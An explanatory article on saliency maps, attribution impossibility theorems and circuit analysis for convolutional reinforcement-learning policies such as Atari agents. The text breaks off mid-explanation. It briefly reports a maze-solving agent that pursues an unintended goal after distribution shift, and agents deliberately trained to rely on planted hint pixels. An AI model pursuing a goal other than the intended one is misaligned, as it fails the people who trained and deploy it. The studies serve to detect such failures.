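# Saliency maps and circuit analysis for convolutional reinforcement learning policies: what they reveal and what they cannot guarantee for new inputs

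## Convolutional policies and the tools used to explain them

A convolutional policy is a neural network that takes an image, usually a video game frame, and outputs a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning trains these networks by reward. Atari 2600 games have been their main test for more than a decade, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) still ranks them as the field's most-used benchmark.

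The best of these policies outscore human players, but none comes with an explanation of how it picks its actions, because the computation is in thousands or millions of numerical weights that no person wrote. Researchers try to explain it with several methods borrowed from image recognition, which in practice they apply to particular images. A policy in use constantly receives new images, so it matters how far an explanation found on some images holds for others.

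### From a frame to an action

A small network might play a game with three actions: up, down and stay. Its input, the observation, is a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The first convolutional layer has 16 filters, each a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights that slides over the frame. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, then adds up the products and a constant. Each filter thus produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers called activations, one for each position. A filter whose weights match a bright horizontal edge gives high activations wherever such an edge appears.

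The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps positive activations and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. Pooling then shrinks each channel, for instance by keeping the largest number in every 2 × 2 block, which leaves 16 channels of 32 × 32. A second convolutional layer with 32 filters combines all 16 channels, and another ReLU and pooling step produce 32 channels of 16 × 16. Each activation now depends on a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, large enough to contain a ball or an enemy. The grid still has the layout of the screen, so a researcher can view a channel as a picture.

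Dense layers do not preserve that layout. The network flattens the 8,192 activations into one list, and each of perhaps 256 dense units takes a weighted sum of the entire list. The final layer produces four numbers. Three are logits, the raw action scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for up, down and stay become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent draws its action at random with these probabilities, so the same frame can lead to different moves.

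The fourth number is the output of the value function, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come. Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point. A network with both outputs is called an actor-critic, where the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) had the policy and value function share every layer except the last.

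Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value function estimated, and less likely if it led to less. It does this by moving the weights along $\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,(R_t - V(s_t))$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ the action taken in situation $s_t$, $R_t$ the discounted reward that followed and $V$ the value estimate. The same updates also move the value estimate towards the rewards received.

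No label in this process marks the ball or the paddle. Whatever the channels end up detecting, reward alone shaped it.

Real agents use variations of this design. The Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) pass an 80 by 80 greyscale frame through four convolutional layers of 32 filters each. The filters move two pixels at a time, which shrinks the image in place of the pooling described above. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so these agents also have a layer with memory. Other agents receive several recent frames stacked together. The maze solver in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters.

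### Saliency maps, feature visualisation and circuits

Researchers use saliency maps to study which part of the image mattered to such a network's decision, feature visualisation to study what a given unit responds to, and circuit analysis to study how the units together compute the action.

The simplest saliency map is a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers, and it carries over to a policy directly:

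$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

Here $x_{ijc}$ is the brightness of colour $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. For each pixel, the formula takes the largest absolute derivative among the three colours. The saliency map is a heatmap of these values drawn over the frame.

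The gradient measures how sensitive the action's logit is to each pixel. If the derivative for a pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005. An attribution divides a network's output, or a change in it, among input pixels or internal activations. The gradient is an attribution in the sense that the effects of small changes to many pixels add up. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would move the logit a lot, but it doesn't measure how much of the current logit is due to that pixel. The absolute value also hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the logit.

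Greydanus and colleagues accept that the gradient has a clear mathematical meaning but find its maps hard to interpret, because following the gradient tends to produce images that no game would display. They instead blur small patches of the screen and record how much the network's output changes. Work on the platform game CoinRun combined integrated gradients, which accumulate the derivative along a path of inputs or activations, with matrix factorisation, which groups channels.

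Every map depends on the output chosen. The derivative of an action's probability $p_a$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x} = p_a \left( \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x} - \sum_b p_b \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x} \right),$$

so it compares the gradient of the action's own logit with the average over all actions. Take a pixel that raises all three logits equally. It glows on the logit map, yet it has no effect on the policy, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. On the probability map the same pixel is dark. The probability map has a flaw of its own: when $p_a$ is close to 1 the whole expression is close to zero, and a near-certain decision yields a nearly blank picture.

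Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw scores, or logits, when they synthesised images for a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps came out sharper. Neither reason is decisive for a policy, because the agent's move depends on how the scores of its actions compare. The derivative of the difference between the "up" and "down" logits is a more direct way to learn why the agent went up rather than down. A map of the value estimate shows which regions affect the agent's estimate of how good the situation is. In the Atari agents, the regions that mattered most to the actor generally differed a great deal from those that mattered most to the critic, so the caption "what the agent attends to" is incomplete unless it also names the output.

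In feature visualisation, researchers hold the network's weights fixed and adjust an image step by step until a chosen unit's activation is high. Simonyan and colleagues did this for the class scores of their classifier, searching for the image $I$ that maximises $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the second term penalises large pixel values. Researchers can instead run many recorded frames through the network and pick those that activate the unit most. Both methods can mislead if the unit responds to several unrelated things, a common condition known as polysemanticity, because a handful of images may show only one of them.

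Neither tool traces the computation from pixels to action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, notes that saliency methods identify which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. Circuits are meant to fill that gap. A circuit is a set of units, and the weights joining them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. In a convolutional policy, the units are mostly channels, and the link between two channels is the slice of filter weights through which one feeds the other. A circuit for "up" in the small network might consist of a channel that marks the ball, another that marks the paddle, and a few dense units that compare their heights.

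The weights stay the same for every frame, so a circuit may explain the policy's behavior on frames beyond those studied, whereas a heatmap describes only one frame. But researchers usually find and test a circuit on a chosen set of inputs, and a different part of the network may produce the behavior on other inputs.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose one channel's activation tracks the height of the ball in every recorded frame of Pong. The policy may rely on that channel, get the ball's height from somewhere else, or use the opponent's paddle, which moves with the ball. More recordings of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, because the quantities rise and fall together in all of them. To distinguish them, a researcher can intervene by changing one quantity, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the action changes.

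In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the researcher sets a channel's activations to zero or to their average, or zeroes the weights applied to them, and runs the same frame again. If the probability of "up" falls sharply, the channel was necessary for that choice on that frame. If the probability doesn't change, the channel may still have been in use, because networks often contain a second route to the same output. Barez and colleagues cite this redundancy as one reason strict proofs of necessity are rare. A sharp fall can also mislead, because setting a channel to zero may put the later layers into a state that no real frame would produce. The fall then reflects that unusual state more than the loss of any particular information.

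Resampling reduces this second problem by replacing activations with those the same network produces on another input. Mini and colleagues studied a maze solver, an agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, and picked out by eye eleven channels that seemed to mark the cheese's position. They then resampled these channels in 200 mazes and checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. Activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed that action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. This difference is evidence that the channels affect the policy through the cheese's position, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

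Steering adds to or overwrites activations while the network runs, to produce a behaviour the researcher chose beforehand. In the maze solver, setting one of 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Such a result shows that the channel can control the action. Ablation and resampling are used to test whether it does so in ordinary play.

A gradient map correctly predicts how tiny changes to single pixels would affect the output, so it supports causal claims about pixels. But a bright patch over the ball does not establish that the policy tracks the ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, explain that the state of the game produces the pixels, the pixels produce the logits, and the logits produce the action. Saliency methods change the pixels directly without changing the state, which can create images the game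 would never draw, and a change in pixels need not correspond to a change in any object. They recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with separate experiments. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow this approach, pairing object-by-object saliency scores with tests of behaviour because the scores alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

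### How playing a game differs from classifying photographs

A policy's action helps determine the next frame, whereas an image classifier's output has no effect on the next image it receives. The effects of many actions combine over long stretches of play. A heatmap explains one decision, but a claim such as "the agent aims at gaps in the wall" concerns hundreds. This feedback also complicates ablation, because an agent with a channel removed soon reaches situations that the intact agent never reached. Researchers can hold the frame fixed and compare the outputs, or let the game continue and compare the scores, and the two comparisons may disagree.

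Successive frames are nearly identical. Mnih and colleagues treat this correlation as an obstacle to training and run several copies of the game in parallel to weaken it. The correlation also makes the policy harder to explain, because a thousand frames from one game contain far less independent evidence than a thousand unrelated photographs, and the policy itself determines which situations appear in those frames.

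Games have the advantage that the program stores the true state, such as the position of every object, so a researcher who can edit that state can have the game itself draw the new frame. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built *Toybox* to allow this, rewriting three Atari games so that an experimenter can pause play, export the state, change it and resume. In one test they used Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and launched the ball at 72 different angles. The agent handled most of them, including angles it had probably never met in training. After some near-vertical launches, however, it kept bouncing the ball on the exact centre of the paddle and made no progress. Ordinary play had given researchers no reason to look for this behaviour.

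JAXtari extends the approach to more than 45 games and lets researchers move or hide objects between steps, or change the rules. When Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on 15 unmodified games and then tested them on altered versions without further training, scores mostly fell.

Editing the game tests a claim about behaviour, but it does not reveal the network's true reason for an action, and there is no known correct explanation to check a heatmap against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) studies the Atari console itself instead of a policy. It rebuilds the console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the reference emulator's memory and screen on 64 games. Every step from joystick to screen is known, so researchers can test an explanation method by comparing its attributions with the real mechanism. A method that passes this test could still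 fail on a trained policy, whose inner workings remain unknown.

### Images nobody has examined

A saliency map is a local explanation, meaning that it applies to only one input. Ablation and resampling results cover more inputs, but only the frames or mazes tested. Generalising from any of these explanations is harder under distribution shift, when the inputs a policy meets later differ from those it was trained on. For example, the maze solver was trained on mazes where the cheese always lay in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese could lie anywhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues, after a shift, a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach. The two goals required nearly the same moves on the training mazes, so good performance there could not show which one the agent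 had learned.

A claim about unexamined images needs a different kind of support from a list of examined ones. The strictest kind is a certificate, a proof that some property of the output holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has examined. For example, a certificate could prove that "up" keeps the highest logit for every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given frame by at most 1% in brightness.

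## Why each new image needs a new saliency map

As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, a policy's logits are a linear function of the pixels, and one gradient describes the effect of any pixel change. A new image usually switches some units on and others off. This changes the gradient, so the old saliency map no longer describes how the logits depend on the pixels.

### A network with two pixels

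Take a policy that receives two pixels, a left one with brightness $x_1$ and a right one with brightness $x_2$, and chooses between jumping and waiting:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_{\text{jump}} = 2h_1 + h_2, \quad z_{\text{wait}} = 1$$

On an image with brightnesses (1, 0.5), both hidden units are on. Unit $h_1$ contributes 2 × (1, 1) to the gradient of the jump logit and $h_2$ contributes (1, −1), for a total of (3, 1), so the saliency map marks the left pixel as three times as important as the right. On the image (0.6, 0.7), the right pixel is brighter, so $h_2$ is off and contributes nothing. The gradient is now (2, 2), and the map marks both pixels as equally important.

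The lines $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = x_2$ cut the square of possible images into four regions. Here is one image from each:

| Image | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Jump logit | Its gradient | P(jump) | P(wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (3, 1) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| B | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | (2, 2) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (1, −1) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
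| D | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Brightening the right pixel raises the jump logit on images A and B but lowers it on image C. On image D, the saliency map is blank.

The maps also stay accurate over different ranges of pixel changes. The gradient at A is exact as long as neither pixel changes by more than 0.25. At B the limit is 0.05, and the heatmaps don't show these limits. Past the limit, even the predicted direction of the logit's change can be wrong. The image (0.6, 0.45) lies in the same region as A and has the same gradient, (3, 1). By this gradient, darkening the right pixel by 0.2 should lower the jump logit from 0.25 to 0.05, but the logit rises to 0.35 because $h_1$ switches off along the way.

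Deep networks have the same structure with far more regions. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that each pattern of active units corresponds to a convex polyhedron of inputs, bounded by one inequality per hidden unit, inside which the network is linear. Neighbouring polyhedra sometimes share the same linear function, so crossing a boundary need not change the gradient. The small game-playing network with 64 by 64 frames described earlier has 98,560 ReLU units, with 65,536 in its first convolutional layer, 32,768 in its second and 256 in its dense layer, and max pooling adds further switches. A flip in a first-layer unit directly affects the gradient only in that unit's 5 by 5 patch, but a dense unit draws on the entire frame, so a single flip there can change the gradient at every pixel.

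*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) counted these boundary crossings in small policies, with 32 to 192 hidden units, that controlled simulated bodies such as a running cheetah. Along a fixed path taken from the finished policy, the number of crossings grew by about 50% over training. The regions were about as dense there as along paths produced by random actions, so training had not given the policy larger regions around familiar states. The number of regions grew roughly in proportion to the number of units. These policies received lists of measurements rather than images, so the figures may not apply to convolutional networks, but they give no reason to expect a gradient to stay the same for long during play.

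### Softmax ties the actions together

The probability of waiting rises from 0.38 on image A to 0.60 on image B, although the wait logit is 1 on both. It rises because the jump logit falls and the two probabilities must add up to 1. A saliency map of the wait logit is blank on every image. A map of the wait probability at A has the gradient (−0.71, −0.24), because whatever raises the jump logit makes waiting less likely.

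This coupling leaves individual logits partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes all the logit gradients but none of the probabilities. If we add $10x_2$ to both logits of the two-pixel policy, the gradient of the jump logit at A goes from (3, 1) to (3, 11). The right pixel now dominates the map, but the agent behaves as before on every image. Reward depends on the logits only through the policy's probabilities, so training on reward does not determine the shared function.

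Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why logit maps look sensible when they could look like anything. They hypothesize that the logits also encode a rough model of what the training images look like. In their experiments, training that strengthened this implicit model made the maps cleaner. A clean outline around an object may therefore reflect what typical images contain more than the decision.

Taking differences removes the arbitrary part. The gradient of $z_{\text{jump}} - z_{\text{wait}}$ at A is (3, 1) with or without the added function. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies the same remedy to class activation maps, which researchers build from a network's internal channels. It replaces the map of a single class with a contrast between classes.

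For agents, the choice of contrast affects which objects a researcher calls important. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) examines a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays its bishop to b6 and traps two black pieces. Removing the white queen, which has no part in the trap, changes the expected return of every move, so earlier methods marked the queen as salient. They also marked a black pawn on c6, because removing it improves a different bishop move, although it doesn't change the value of the chosen move. The paper's alternative, SARFA, removes each feature in turn and measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the chosen action's softmax share. It combines this with a term $K$, which shrinks towards zero as the removal changes the relative values of the other actions more, into the score $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$. Both the queen and the pawn score low under this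 method.

Leaving out the queen seems right. Leaving out the pawn is more debatable, because if the pawn lowers the value of a rival move, it helps explain why the program preferred the chosen move, even though it has no bearing on why that move is good. Forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. These results measure how well the maps helped people find good moves, which a map can do without matching the program's computation.

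The shared part can be informative. Some agents output an estimated return for each action instead of logits, and what these estimates have in common reflects how good the situation is. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five methods on agents of this type in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. SARFA was best at finding the pixels that separated one action from another, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the on-screen score. The other methods regularly highlighted the score, which is a good indicator of the situation's value.

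### What the weights settle for every image

Activations, gradients and maps change with the image, but the weights are fixed, so we can use them to prove some properties for every image. In the two-pixel policy, the left pixel enters both hidden units with a positive weight, and both units enter the jump logit with a positive weight, so brightening the left pixel cannot lower the jump logit on any image. The left-pixel gradients in the table (3, 2, 1 and 0) are consistent with this, but no number of such gradients would prove it without the weights or some other argument covering the remaining regions.

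The weights also limit the probabilities. The jump logit can't fall below 0, and with brightnesses between 0 and 1 it can't exceed 2, so P(jump) stays between 0.27 and 0.73 on every possible image.

Such claims are easy to make here because the signs agree. In a trained convolutional policy, a pixel typically affects an action through thousands of routes, some positive and some negative, and which routes contribute depends on which units are active. Reading an algorithm from the weights, as others have attempted for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, usually also requires an assumption about the activations that occur in play. The claim then covers the images that satisfy that assumption, which can still be many more than anyone has examined.

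### The impossibility theorems

If the gradient is reliable only nearby, it is tempting to use a method that takes in a wider range of inputs. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

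For image A and a black baseline, the gradient of the jump logit is (1, −1) along the first two thirds of the line from the baseline to A and (3, 1) along the rest. The scores are 1.67 for the left pixel and −0.17 for the right. They add up to 1.5, the difference between the jump logit at A and at the baseline. Brightening the right pixel at A raises the jump logit, but the pixel's score is negative because its gradient is negative for the darker images along the first two thirds of the line.

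Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no way of interpreting the scores can fix this in general. Their result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, or minus the average output over a set of baselines. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

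A single pixel is enough to show why these properties cause trouble. Let its brightness be 0.8 and the baseline 0, and compare three models:

- $f(x) = x$
- $f(x) = 2x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.6)$
- $f(x) = 2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.4)$

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the actual brightness, so completeness forces the pixel's score to be 0.8 in each. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises the output of $x$, lowers that of the model that bends at 0.6, and doesn't change that of the model that bends at 0.4. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. The same problem occurs in images with many pixels because, by linearity, each pixel in a sum keeps its own score.

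The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, whose outputs can vary flexibly between the baseline and the neighbourhood in question, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Suppose a researcher uses the scores to decide whether brightening a pixel near this image would raise the output or whether the output does not depend on it there. For any decision rule, the worst-case probabilities of correctly identifying each case add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

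The theorem covers the worst case over all models in the class, and a trained policy is not built to defeat an attribution method, so integrated gradients may still work well on a particular network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained image models, and the answers were again close to chance. Anyone who relies on such scores should therefore show that they work for the policy at hand.

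The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it gives the right direction for sufficiently small changes, but how small they must be varies from image to image, as images A and B illustrate. For larger changes, they recommend testing the model directly by perturbing the image at random within the neighbourhood of interest, running the network each time and recording how the output changes. The result is statistical and holds for the neighbourhood sampled. Covering every image in that neighbourhood requires the bounds over sets of inputs that certificates rely on.

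Later work has mostly looked for ways around the two properties, completeness and linearity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) supports this approach by proving that the usual axioms tend to force similar attributions, so switching between methods that obey them changes little. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear. It compares scores only with one another, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. The theorem doesn't cover this method, but it also doesn't cover a method that returns the same map for every model, so accuracy has to be established separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering few suggestions for what to do next. It proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and it scores whole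 groups instead. For a game policy, a group might be all the pixels of one enemy.

Correlated features can also make saliency maps differ between training runs. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, so one policy could rely on the paddle and another, equally good, on the ball. A feature ranking faithful to each policy would have to differ between the two, so it would not be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds on this conflict in a short, computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful and stable while also ordering every pair. A map of one trained agent may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way, even on the same image.

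### Tests with randomised networks

An earlier and more basic worry was that some maps hardly depended on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Maps that reflect what the network learned should differ in both comparisons.

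Gradient maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, produced nearly the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signed scores stopped correlating with the original ones almost at once, a change that visual inspection had missed.

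The tests became a common way to choose between methods, but critics later found problems with them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail the tests because of the task used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. When they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. It also highlighted the right photograph when a network had to classify one of two placed side by side.

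Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults in the randomisation tests. First, random noise does extremely well on them because two noise maps never resemble each other, so the tests favour methods with noisy maps. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so even an accurate map may change little. Image D in the two-pixel example is an extreme case, because both hidden units are off and the jump map is blank whatever the output weights are. An accurate map ought to stay the same when those weights are randomised. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see which regions affected the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation tests.

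The replies don't refute the principle that a map must depend on the network it explains, but they do undermine using the tests to rank methods. A failed test is a reason to investigate, as Huber and colleagues did. They ran the weight test on 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games and found that the blur-based maps of Greydanus and colleagues barely changed when the output layer was randomized. Those maps add up changes over all actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the output weights.

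### The case for local maps

The strongest defence of saliency maps, even granting all of these limits, is that they explain single decisions. A developer may want to know why an agent jumped into a pit on one particular frame. The gradient of the difference between "jump" and "wait" correctly identifies which small changes to that frame would have made jumping less likely. The same pixels may not matter on the next frame, but a new map takes only one more backward pass. On this view, critics are wrong to fault a map for not applying to other frames, because it was only meant to explain one.

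Recent work on attribution supports keeping the questions separate. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) distinguishes attributing an output at one input from counterfactual explanation, which describes what it would take to get a different output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them, such as which output is explained, which baseline is used and how the input is perturbed. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

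Computing a new saliency map for each frame works for someone investigating a decision after the fact, provided they say which output they explained and how large a change to the input they considered. It doesn't support the claim, often made alongside a heatmap, that the agent "watches the ball", because that claim is about other frames. Although new maps are quick to compute, they also don't help someone deciding whether to deploy the agent, because the frames that person is worried about don't exist yet.

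## Atari agents: finding what matters by blurring the screen

A gradient estimates how a network's outputs would change if a pixel got slightly darker. Someone watching an agent play Pong usually wants to know about the effect of a larger change, such as whether the agent would still have moved up if it couldn't see the ball. Greydanus and colleagues applied a method for answering such questions to game-playing agents. They blur a small part of the screen, run the network again and measure how much its outputs change. Researchers still compare new saliency maps for agents with this method, and they designed several of the newer maps to fix its flaws.

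### Blur, rerun, compare

To blur a frame $x$ around a chosen pixel, Greydanus and colleagues mix it with a blurred copy of itself, $b$:

$$x' = x + m \odot (b - x)$$

The copy $b$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ is a smooth bump centred on the chosen pixel, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The result is almost entirely the blurred copy near the centre and practically the original frame 15 pixels away.

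The network then processes the altered frame, with all earlier frames left as they were. Two scores record the effect, one for the policy and one for the value function:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - z' \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$$

The vector $z$ holds the logits of all actions before the blur, and $z'$ holds them after it. If a blur changes the logits of up, down and stay from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the patch scores 0.5. Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 extra runs of the network and gives a 16 by 16 grid of scores. The researchers enlarge this grid and draw it over the game, in blue for the policy and red for the value.

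For a small blur that changes the pixels by $v$, each logit changes by about $\nabla z \cdot v$. The score therefore uses the gradient only along $v$, the direction that removes detail at one spot. Greydanus and colleagues suspect that this is why their maps are easier to read than plain gradient maps. They chose a blur over the grey squares that others had used on photographs because a square adds edges and a colour of its own. The added grey might, for example, raise a classifier's confidence that a photograph shows an elephant.

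They describe the blur as making the policy less certain where the ball is, but it nearly deletes small objects. A white square of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background keeps only about 7% of its brightness at the centre of the mask. A large area of one colour changes only near its edges, so its interior scores close to zero however much the policy depends on it.

### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

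Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent for each of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, using 40 million frames per game, and all three played well above human baselines. They then made saliency videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and looked for patterns by eye.

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. In the saliency maps, the agent's own paddle was bright while the ball approached, and almost everything else was dark, including the ball. After the winning shot, only the ball was bright. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits a fully predictable game, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent. They had earlier guessed from ordinary video that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

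The maps don't establish that conclusion, because these agents have memory and the method blurs only the current frame. After ten frames showing the ball, the network's memory may contain enough information to predict its current position, so blurring the ball in one frame could change the policy little even if the policy depends on the ball throughout. Matches against a different opponent would test the claim of overfitting more directly. Greydanus and colleagues probed the memory by shrinking its contents by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, but they point out that the policy may be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

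In Space Invaders, a single alien lit up on the policy map before the agent fired at it, and then on the value map as the reward approached. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent aimed at individual aliens instead of firing into the group. The Breakout agent had learned to dig a tunnel through the brick wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and score quickly. The far left of the wall lit up on the value map within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70, whereas the researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to be bright from early in the game. They interpreted this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". Atrey and colleagues later tested interpretations like these by editing the game itself.

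The maps were also useful for agents that played badly. In the racing game Enduro, the map was bright over the distant mountains but not over the car ahead. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several half-trained agents were bright over the corridors and dark over the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. This is a good way to use a heatmap, because the map pointed to a fault that the researchers could confirm without it.

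### Agents with a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained agents to play well for the wrong reasons, to check whether the maps could expose them. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, one per action, and lit the pixel for the action that a strong expert agent ranked highest. They trained one set of agents to predict the expert's moves from these screens. They trained a control set the same way but gave its hint pixels random values, so those agents had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents matched or beat human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

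In all three games, the saliency maps clearly highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that could use them but not for the controls. Both kinds of agent received the same sort of blur in the same place, so the blur alone cannot explain the difference.

The researchers then showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. According to Greydanus, in a blog post about the work, the students had little or no experience with such agents. They had to decide which agent had the more robust strategy:

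| | Hint-using agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The number of people who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for some of the gain. The maps did less to help people describe the control agent. When asked what information the agent mainly used, 41.9% named the ball before seeing the maps and 32.3% did afterwards, probably because the maps highlighted the paddle, the ball and the bricks together.

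Maier and colleagues observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had planted the feature themselves. The planted hint was also easy to find because it sat alone in a fixed place and contained the entire answer. This success shows that the method can detect such a cue, but cues in ordinary play overlap, move and duplicate one another.

### Scoring the chosen action

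The score $S_\pi$ adds up changes in all the logits, so a patch can score highly without affecting the agent's choice. Puri and colleagues identified this flaw using the chess example described earlier, where the map highlighted a queen and a pawn that had no part in a bishop's attack. An earlier method by Iyer and co-workers measures only the drop in the chosen action's estimated return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how this method first uses template matching to locate whole objects on the screen, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. But its score is also high for an object whose removal lowers the estimated return of every action equally.

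SARFA, the method of Puri and colleagues, addresses both problems with the score introduced earlier, $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$. The drop $\Delta p$ in the chosen action's softmax share measures specificity, and $K$ measures relevance. To compute $K$, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the remaining ones and compares the resulting distributions for the original screen $s$ and the altered screen $s'$:

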